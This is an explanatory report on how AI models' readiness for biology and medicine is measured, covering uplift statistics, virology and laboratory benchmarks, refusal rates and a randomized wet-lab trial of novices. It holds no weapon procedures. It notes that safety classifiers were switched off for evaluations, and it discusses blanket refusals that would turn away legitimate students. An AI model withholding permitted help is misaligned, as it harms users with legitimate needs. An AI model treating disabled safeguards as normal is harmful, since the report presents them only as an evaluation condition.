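# Are frontier AI models ready for high-stakes biological and medical questions, and how is readiness measured?

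## What would it mean for a model to be ready?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which take questions on any subject, including biology and medicine. In these two fields, a correct answer can do serious harm if it helps someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and so can a wrong answer if it leads a patient to stay at home with a condition that needs hospital treatment.

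Whether a model is ready depends on the danger being considered. For misuse, a model is ready if its release leaves people who mean harm little more capable than they already were with a search engine and a library. For medical use, it is ready if people who act on its answers fare at least as well as they would have with whatever else they had, which may be a doctor, a website or nothing. Both definitions compare the world with the model to the world without it, and much of the difficulty in measuring readiness is making that comparison fair.

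Greater ability tends to increase the danger of misuse and reduce the danger of medical error. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that the company's newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the improvement is what one would expect. In laboratory work, a model's mistakes unintentionally hinder the people using it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes volunteers who became badly confused after an AI model gave them false details about the laboratory's equipment. A more accurate model would have spared them this confusion, even if they had intended harm.

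A refusal, in which a model declines a request it has learned to treat as harmful, withholds help from attackers and also from anyone with a legitimate need who asks something similar. Telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance is not a refusal in this sense, and may be the best answer available. Developers cannot always separate dangerous questions from useful ones because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate research and weapons work. The laboratory study suggests that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common equipment, but such a rule would also turn away biology students. For this reason, Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, argues for managed access to powerful tools rather than blanket prohibition.

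### How many people ask about health

More than 300 million people a week already bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 23 July. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million did so on any given day. Some of the rise reflects the growth of ChatGPT itself, which passed a billion weekly users in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Some may reflect wording, since July's "health-related questions" is a looser category than January's "healthcare".

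Independent survey data show lower but still substantial use of chatbots for health in the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, including 25% who use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% who use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's own survey had found that three in five adults had used AI tools for health in the previous three months. The gap is wide enough that OpenAI's figure deserves some caution.

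Nearly all the people in the Pew survey who used chatbots for health information called the information at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence that it was accurate, because people may also find a chatbot's answers helpful when it wrongly reassures them.

What these people would do without a chatbot matters as much as their number. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 14% of recent users said they could not afford a doctor's visit. If a model refuses to answer these users, they may get no advice.

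### Uplift

Researchers who study misuse call the model's contribution "uplift": how much better people do a task with an AI model than similar people do it without one. The people without the model form the control group, and they usually have ordinary internet access. Let *p*(model) be the share of people who succeed with the model and *p*(control) the share who succeed without it. There are two ways to compare them:

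- Absolute uplift = *p*(model) − *p*(control)
- Relative uplift = *p*(model) ÷ *p*(control)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 people complete a laboratory task using only the internet, and 20 of 100 similar people complete it using the internet and a model. The absolute uplift is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points, or one extra success for every ten people given the model. The relative uplift is 20% ÷ 10% = 2. It would be accurate to report this result as either a doubling or a gain of ten percentage points.

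The result would also be statistically weak. With groups of this size, the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to about 20 points. The result is therefore borderline at the usual 5% significance level and falls well short of the 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts for novel causal claims.

The two measures come apart when success is rare. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds without a model and five in 100,000 succeed with one. The ratio is now 5, which sounds much worse than 2, yet the difference is only 0.004 percentage points. If the task is a piece of coursework, nobody need care. If the task is a biological attack, the sum to do is

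extra expected harm = number of attempts × absolute uplift × harm per success.

If a model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.00004, then with 1,000 attempts and a million deaths per success it adds 1,000 × 0.00004 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 expected deaths, even though the most likely outcome, with or without the model, is that every attempt fails. A small absolute change in probability can matter a great deal when the harm is catastrophic. The weakness of the argument is that nobody knows any of the three factors well, and the number of attempts may rise if a model makes an attack look feasible to people who would not otherwise have tried.

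No trial could measure such rates directly. With 100 people in each group, probably no one in either group would succeed, and zero successes out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Evaluators instead test intermediate steps that enough people complete to allow a comparison, then use the results to infer how people would do on the whole task.

Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that RAND researchers have applied the word to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant improvement from one model version to the next. The word also implies a gain, although a trial can show that a model made people perform worse.

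Choosing a control group is also difficult. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as the increase over what other publicly available tools allow (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). But those tools change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, and that members of a control group can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Both shrink the measured difference. Removing all AI from the control group gives a cleaner experiment but a less realistic baseline. If AI is left in, each study measures only what the newest model adds, so five generations of models could each add a little without any one study showing the total increase.

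### Who is the model helping, and to do what?

An uplift figure means little without a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what route, and which step an AI model would make easier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the route to a biological attack into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on that long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

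Who uses the model matters just as much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting support, but are still limited by a lack of expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States start from a high baseline, so their relative uplift may be low, but even a modest improvement could matter more in the hands of specialists with advanced laboratories. A ratio can hide this, since a rise from 80 to 90 successes in 100 is a ratio of only 1.125 but the same ten-point gain as the doubling from 10 to 20 in the arithmetic above.

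A study's participants have to match its threat model. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, were interested in people with minimal training, so for the biological part of their study they recruited people who had completed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a life sciences degree. A study like this cannot show how much the same model would help a trained virologist.

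There is disagreement about how many people would carry out a biological attack if they had help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skill does not imply wanting to use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that people who already have the motive could get the skill from a model. The rarity of attacks is reassuring about trained biologists, but it tells us much less about what people who have never had the ability would do if they gained it.

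Knowing a procedure is also not enough to carry it out. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down, such as how to tell that a step has gone wrong and what to try next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that evaluators measure five things separately: finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A model could help a great deal with finding information and planning but hardly at all with physical execution. Similarly, in medicine, a model may be able to identify which symptoms signal an emergency, but the patient still has to mention them, understand the reply and act on it.

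Developers use thresholds and safeguards to connect these judgements to decisions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that a capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a model may need closer scrutiny or stronger protection. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses "safeguard" to mean a measure to prevent people from misusing a model.

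### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence on both dangers ranges from tests that involve no user at all to observation of real use.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, is the type of evaluation furthest from real life. There are many benchmarks because they are easy to repeat and let evaluators compare models. They test the model alone, so a high score shows that the model has the knowledge but doesn't show whether anyone could use it.

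In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model, follow up on its answers and change tactics, much as a determined attacker would, to make it produce harmful or wrong output. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a good way to prove that a dangerous capability exists, but a poor way to judge whether non-experts as a group would do better with the model. An expert knows what to ask and can spot bad answers that a novice would often miss.

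Trials with human participants test a model's effect by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. Some trials take place entirely on a computer and others in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. Randomisation lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the model, provided that the model does not change midway and the control group does not cheat. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates trials of uplift among experts as the most relevant evidence on biological risk, but adds that only Anthropic runs them, that they follow no common standard, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks, computer-based analyses and laboratory studies.

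The most realistic evidence comes from studies of actual use, in which researchers follow patients or clinicians who rely on a model for real decisions. Such studies are possible in medicine, but no one could ethically run one on biological weapons. Guerra says that her field relies on "snapshots" because the end-to-end risk is so hard to test. Judgements about misuse will therefore always involve extrapolation from partial tests, but developers of medical tools have less excuse for stopping at a benchmark.

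Even in medicine, researchers may test something other than what patients use. Most evaluations send questions through an API, an interface for software, because it is faster than typing into a chatbot. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patient questions to two GPT models through both the API and the chatbot, three times each. Answers to the same question differed between the two in length, readability and how often they asked the user for more information, and some of these differences went in opposite directions for the two models. The clinical content varied much less, which is somewhat reassuring. But Pu and colleagues used single questions in new sessions, with no medical records or chat history, and they expect the gap could be wider in ordinary use.

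## How well do models do biology on their own?

On several written tests of practical biology, the best models now outscore the specialists who took them. The conclusions a score supports depend on how the questions were written, how the answers were marked and which experts were chosen for comparison.

### Building a biology benchmark

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this by asking indirect questions. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists drew up threat models for each field, then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.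 The benchmark was also meant to help researchers study "unlearning", the removal of chosen knowledge from a model after training.

WMDP is now mostly of historical interest. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found it largely saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes between them. They also thought many of its questions were more like a science quiz than laboratory work.

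LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse introduced in 2024, came closer to biologists' everyday work. Its questions involve finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. In its ProtocolQA section, the question-writer takes a published protocol (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure), introduces an error, and asks the model to work out what is wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that a person in a real laboratory could look up the correct version.

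By 2026, models had nearly saturated or surpassed human performance on several parts of LAB-Bench, so Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built a harder successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks. For the new ProtocolQA, they hired biologists to plant errors in longer protocols, some of them unpublished. Each error had to cause an unambiguous failure, and the model had to name the single change that would explain the failure. On the skills both benchmarks cover, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open-ended answers and more realistic settings, such as having to find the right paper before reading a figure in it.

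### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is probably the most informative of the widely used tests. Its 322 questions, many of which include an image, are about practical problems in virology laboratories, especially experiments that have gone wrong. The questions are meant to be relevant to practical work and to have answers that people can't find on the internet, and they often draw on tacit knowledge. They cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material and general techniques that any molecular biologist would know.

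Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, according to the VCT paper as Ho and Berg quote it.

A score of 22% looks terrible, and on a four-option test it would be slightly worse than guessing. But VCT uses a multiple-response format, in which the person or model must pick out all the correct statements to get the mark. Suppose, for illustration, that every question had five statements, and that mistakes on them were independent. Then

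chance of getting the mark = (chance of judging one statement correctly)⁵.

Someone guessing at random would score 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An expert who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Experts could therefore know their subject fairly well and still have a low average, because the questions are difficult and experts get credit only if they judge all five statements correctly.

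Leading models had already passed the expert average on VCT by June 2025, when Ho and Berg published their review, although it was the only one of the three most common tests that models had not yet saturated. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored every expert. Newer models may have scored higher.

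Assuming five statements per question, GPT-5.5's score of 52% corresponds to judging about 88% of statements correctly, compared with 74% for the experts. This makes the improvement look smaller than the overall scores do, where GPT-5.5 more than doubled the experts' result. But there is a case for the harsh marking, since one wrong piece of advice can ruin an experiment, and by that standard GPT-5.5 still got nearly half the questions wrong.

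Refusals can complicate these comparisons. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests, and GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions. On a related SecureBio test about pathogens of particular concern, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, the scores will understate how much a cautious model knows. If they leave refusals out, they are comparing models on different questions, and nobody knows whether the ones a model answered were easier. SecureBio sensibly reports both refusal rates and corrected scores, but a corrected score deserves little weight when the model answered only a tenth of the questions.

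### Protocols and troubleshooting

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar pattern with its own unpublished questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an open-ended biology test with more than 280 questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, which works out to about 61%.

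The models' lead over experts was larger on questions about troubleshooting experiments. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. A model first beat AISI's experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by the time of the report, every frontier model AISI tested could.

Models took longer to do well on questions about images. AISI wrote questions that imitate a beginner asking for help with a photograph, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish or a reading on a piece of equipment. Experts averaged 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions. Models gave much worse answers than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would until mid-2025, when some outperformed the experts for the first time. This matters for threat models involving novices, who often cannot describe in words what they see.

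AISI also asked models to write whole protocols for dual-use procedures and scored each protocol from 1 to 10 for feasibility. A score below 5 meant the protocol lacked at least one essential component. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked a selection of these in a wet lab to validate the scores, which is valuable because a protocol can read well and still fail.

Few evaluators have the resources to do this for every answer, so they increasingly use language models as graders. AISI does, and says that validating these graders remains a significant focus of its work. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2025) found that a model could provide relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, but concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. A grader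 that rewards fluent, complete-looking answers would score models too highly relative to human experts who answer tersely.

Models do less well when a task has several steps that all have to be right. In AISI's tests, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a small circular piece of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering), but they struggled to complete the design and made errors such as joining sequences in the wrong order. Laurent and colleagues also found models unreliable at handling long sequences exactly, and very poor when they first had to retrieve the sequence from a database. Software tools helped models a lot with handling sequences but did not solve the problem of retrieving them.

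### What can distort a score

Saturation is partly a problem of wasted questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report from August, analysed benchmark results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

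chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

If a model's ability is 4 units above a question's difficulty, the formula gives it a 98.2% chance of success. A model one unit better has a 99.3% chance, so the question hardly distinguishes between them. On a question whose difficulty is midway between the two models' abilities, their chances are 38% and 62%.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, though a set of harder tasks still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in these harder tasks, which in theory are the ones relevant to real-world risk. The average score on an old benchmark may therefore barely move, making the benchmark look saturated, while models improve on the questions evaluators should care about.

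Leaked questions, by contrast, inflate scores, because a model that saw a question and its answer during training may answer correctly only from memory. Public benchmarks such as WMDP and LABBench2 face this risk. Laurent and colleagues reduced it by asking about obscure database entries, but any question they publish can end up in the next model's training data. AISI keeps its questions private, which protects them but also prevents outsiders from judging their quality. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because they thought private testing was holding back research. Continually writing new questions is the only obvious way to allow outside scrutiny while limiting leaks.

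The choice of experts can make the same model answers look better or worse. AISI's definition of an expert could include someone with four years' experience in biosecurity policy, who might know a lot about pathogens but little about why a cell culture has died. VCT sets a tougher standard by comparing models with virologists working within their own sub-areas. However, SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions in a test, which can make individual results noisy. On World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, the only expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered just two questions.

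### Proposals that reached the laboratory

Two experiments went beyond written answers by carrying out what a model proposed. Both used harmless materials, and both involved OpenAI, which made the model.

The first, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), describes work with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio to improve a cloning procedure, which joins pieces of DNA and gets bacteria to copy the result. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations of the joining step. Scientists tried them and counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and the best results went into the next prompt. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways to improve the step in which bacteria take up the DNA, in a single round. Together, the best joining method and the best uptake method produced 79 times as many verified clones as the standard procedure from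 the same amount of DNA.

Most of that gain came from the uptake step, which improved 36-fold through a simple change in how scientists handled the cells. The joining method was more original and improved the result 2.6-fold, but OpenAI does not expect it to compete with the standard method for most purposes. The scientists initially tested each variation only once, and many of the leading ones did less well when repeated. The final figures rest on three repeats. OpenAI compared GPT-5's suggestions with an existing procedure, not with suggestions from biologists given the same number of attempts. So the experiment shows that the model can find useful improvements, but not that it finds them better than people do.

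OpenAI says that the only human intervention was to carry out the protocols and upload the data, but that describes only the loop itself. People had also chosen the problem, decided how to measure success and written the standard prompt. They postponed proposals that needed reagents the laboratory did not have, and they retested the winners. The partners also had a robot run one of the improved protocols. Its relative improvement was nearly the same as the scientists' (2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the scientists), but its colony counts were about ten times lower, so human skill still made a large difference even with identical instructions.

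The second experiment automated most of the manual work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make protein in a test-tube mixture instead of in living cells. The combined system designed and ran the experiments, analysed the data and proposed new hypotheses. OpenAI says the mixture is hard to optimise by intuition because it has many interacting components. The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that cost per gram fell by 40% compared with the previous state of the art, while protein per litre rose by 27%.

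R&D World puts the total at 36,000 experiments over six months, about 200 a day, with "minimal human intervention". People at OpenAI and Ginkgo still chose the goal and connected GPT-5 to equipment Ginkgo had already built. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable and the limitations significant. Comparing the results with earlier work cannot separate the value of GPT-5's reasoning from the value of running so many experiments.

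These results are evidence that models can do more than pass exams. But both problems had a clear numerical target and quick feedback, and willing specialists worked on them in well-equipped laboratories. Someone trying to make a weapon in secret would probably have none of these advantages.

### From a high score to a real danger

Li and colleagues warned from the start that their test was better at ruling out dangerous models than at identifying them. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps.

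Invented numbers can illustrate the asymmetry between passing and failing. Suppose that 99% of models that could seriously help an attacker would pass a certain test, as would 50% of models that could not. A pass then roughly doubles the odds that a model is dangerous (0.99 ÷ 0.50), while a fail divides them by 50 (0.50 ÷ 0.01). Now suppose that general progress in AI means that 90% of the harmless models pass too. A pass now raises the odds by only a tenth. Saturation therefore weakens the case for alarm as well as the case for reassurance, because nearly every new model passes and the test provides little information about any of them.

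Ho and Berg note that written tests generally do not measure hands-on tacit knowledge or access to suitable laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Laurent and colleagues add that their benchmark leaves out practical execution, unclear goals and the weeks of repeated attempts that real research involves. A model's score also does not show what a novice could achieve with the model, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested separately in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

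Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate these obstacles. Virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other bottlenecks, and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory. Some tacit knowledge can be put into words, and VCT tests it. If a model outscores virologists on troubleshooting, anyone who thought text could not convey such knowledge should change their mind, though the question of manual skill remains open.

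Benchmarks, then, are best used as cheap screening tests. Evaluators can skip an expensive trial if a model scores low, but have good reason to run one if it scores high. Ho and Berg reached much the same view in 2025. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, although they did not consider the existing evaluations strong evidence that models could do so. They suggested running more thorough studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, since studying every new model this way might cost too much.

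Laboratory trials can mislead too. A trial may overstate the danger if the organisers choose an easy task or supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It may understate the danger if it lasts only a few weeks or if the volunteers are less motivated than a determined attacker.

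## Do models help novices at the laboratory bench?

In the largest published trial of its kind, large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, did not significantly improve novices' chances of completing a sequence of laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.2% of volunteers with access to the models completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and several of its other results suggest there may be one.

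### How the trial worked

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were not typical of the public, because most were undergraduates in science or engineering, and those who took a reasoning test at the end scored, on average, about one standard deviation above the norm.

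An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI models. Over eight weeks they worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks: measuring out liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three formed the core sequence, because anyone making a virus from scratch would need all three skills. The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

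The model group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These are separate programs that block or flag requests and answers they classify as dangerous, so the trial measured what the models could do for someone who had already bypassed them. For the other group, firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 participants in that group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

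Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, putting the main outcome on public record before participants started, so they could not later pick whichever result looked best. Participants knew whether they had AI models, but the people who assessed their samples and analysed the data did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups together before assessment. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but they still did not know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

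These precautions matter partly because one of the study's three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers with an interest in a finding of little uplift. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

### Results for each task

Hong and colleagues tested whether the models helped, but not whether they hurt. P in the table is therefore the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if the models made no difference.

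| Task | With models | Internet only | Relative uplift (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three core tasks) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring out liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
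| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and its lead in growing cells was close to significant. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). That figure calls for caution because it excludes people who left early. Their assigned group may have affected whether they stayed, which weakens the random assignment. The team also did not correct for testing several tasks. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In the full results, however, the model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts.

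Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps to see how far people got. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead can show up several times.

After the main result came out null, the team pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which gives a probability for each possible size of effect. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so that results on one task inform the estimates for the others, and they allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with AI models succeed about 1.4 times as often as people with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 12% of people complete a task with the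 internet alone, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that about 17% complete it with AI models.

In the pooled analysis, the probability that the models helped was about 85%, leaving roughly one chance in seven that they made no difference or did harm. The team chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it should count for less than the preregistered one, but a modest benefit is still a better guess than no benefit.

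### What a trial of this size could detect

A result that is not significant means that chance could explain the difference between the groups, not that the true difference is zero. In the core sequence, the model group did 1.4 percentage points worse, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. Doubling the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would be a gain of 6.6 points, which is just inside that interval. A gain of 15 points is well outside it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it provides little evidence on whether the models doubled novices' chances.

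Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people each group needs:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,

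*n* = 2.8² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317.

That would take roughly 320 people per group, and the trial had about 76. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used needs about 250, still more than three times what they had. They calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success, here a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%, only 36% of the time.

After pilot work, the team expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that gap. The number of people needed rises steeply as the expected difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

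The main result rested on nine people who finished all three core tasks, four with models and five without. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, the rates in the table would predict that about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet-only group would finish all three. The actual rates were well above that, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus, and probably also because a few able people kept succeeding. If random assignment had put one or two of them in the other group, more people could have finished with models than without.

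### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded at least one image. Some barely used the models. People who used them more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success, but the comparison is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

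The models' mistakes seem to have mattered most in assembling DNA. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but assembling DNA required the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and they frequently got both wrong. AISI found a similar weakness when it asked models to design plasmids by themselves. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

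Novices were ill-equipped to catch these errors. Benchmarks don't capture this problem because experts write the questions in precise technical language. The trial may also understate what novices could do with more practice using the models. Hong and colleagues think that novices' difficulty catching errors and their limited practice could help explain why the models looked so much better on benchmarks than in the trial.

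Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach the technique better than reading about it. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill people normally learn from a mentor, so free videos and repeated attempts can replace at least some personal teaching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

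The success rates, though low, probably overstate what novices could do from scratch, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not require participants to use what they made in one task for the next.

### What forecasters expected

Most experts had predicted a much larger effect. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group to complete the core sequence.

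The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. These groups are small, so their ranking is uncertain. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the most optimistic about beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn.

The result only slightly changed forecasters' views of the overall danger. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability of a deliberate or accidental human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because novices with chatbots are only one possible cause of such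 an outbreak.

Forecasters said they would respond more strongly to a positive result. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These predictions may be too low, even though the forecasters' earlier ones were too high. Parry and colleagues point out that models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

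### The Los Alamos pilot

Earlier wet-lab studies were much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten people who had no laboratory experience, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They tried to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

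On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three. Laboratory analysis then found the intended protein in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

None of this is statistically convincing. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, sometimes with the wording of a prompt, so the later figures do not measure what people could do without expert help.

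The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the model. An earlier version of the study used a form of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, which often told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Switching to o1, in a mode that searches the web at length before answering, seemed to solve this. Volunteers then complained that reading the long answers slowed them down.

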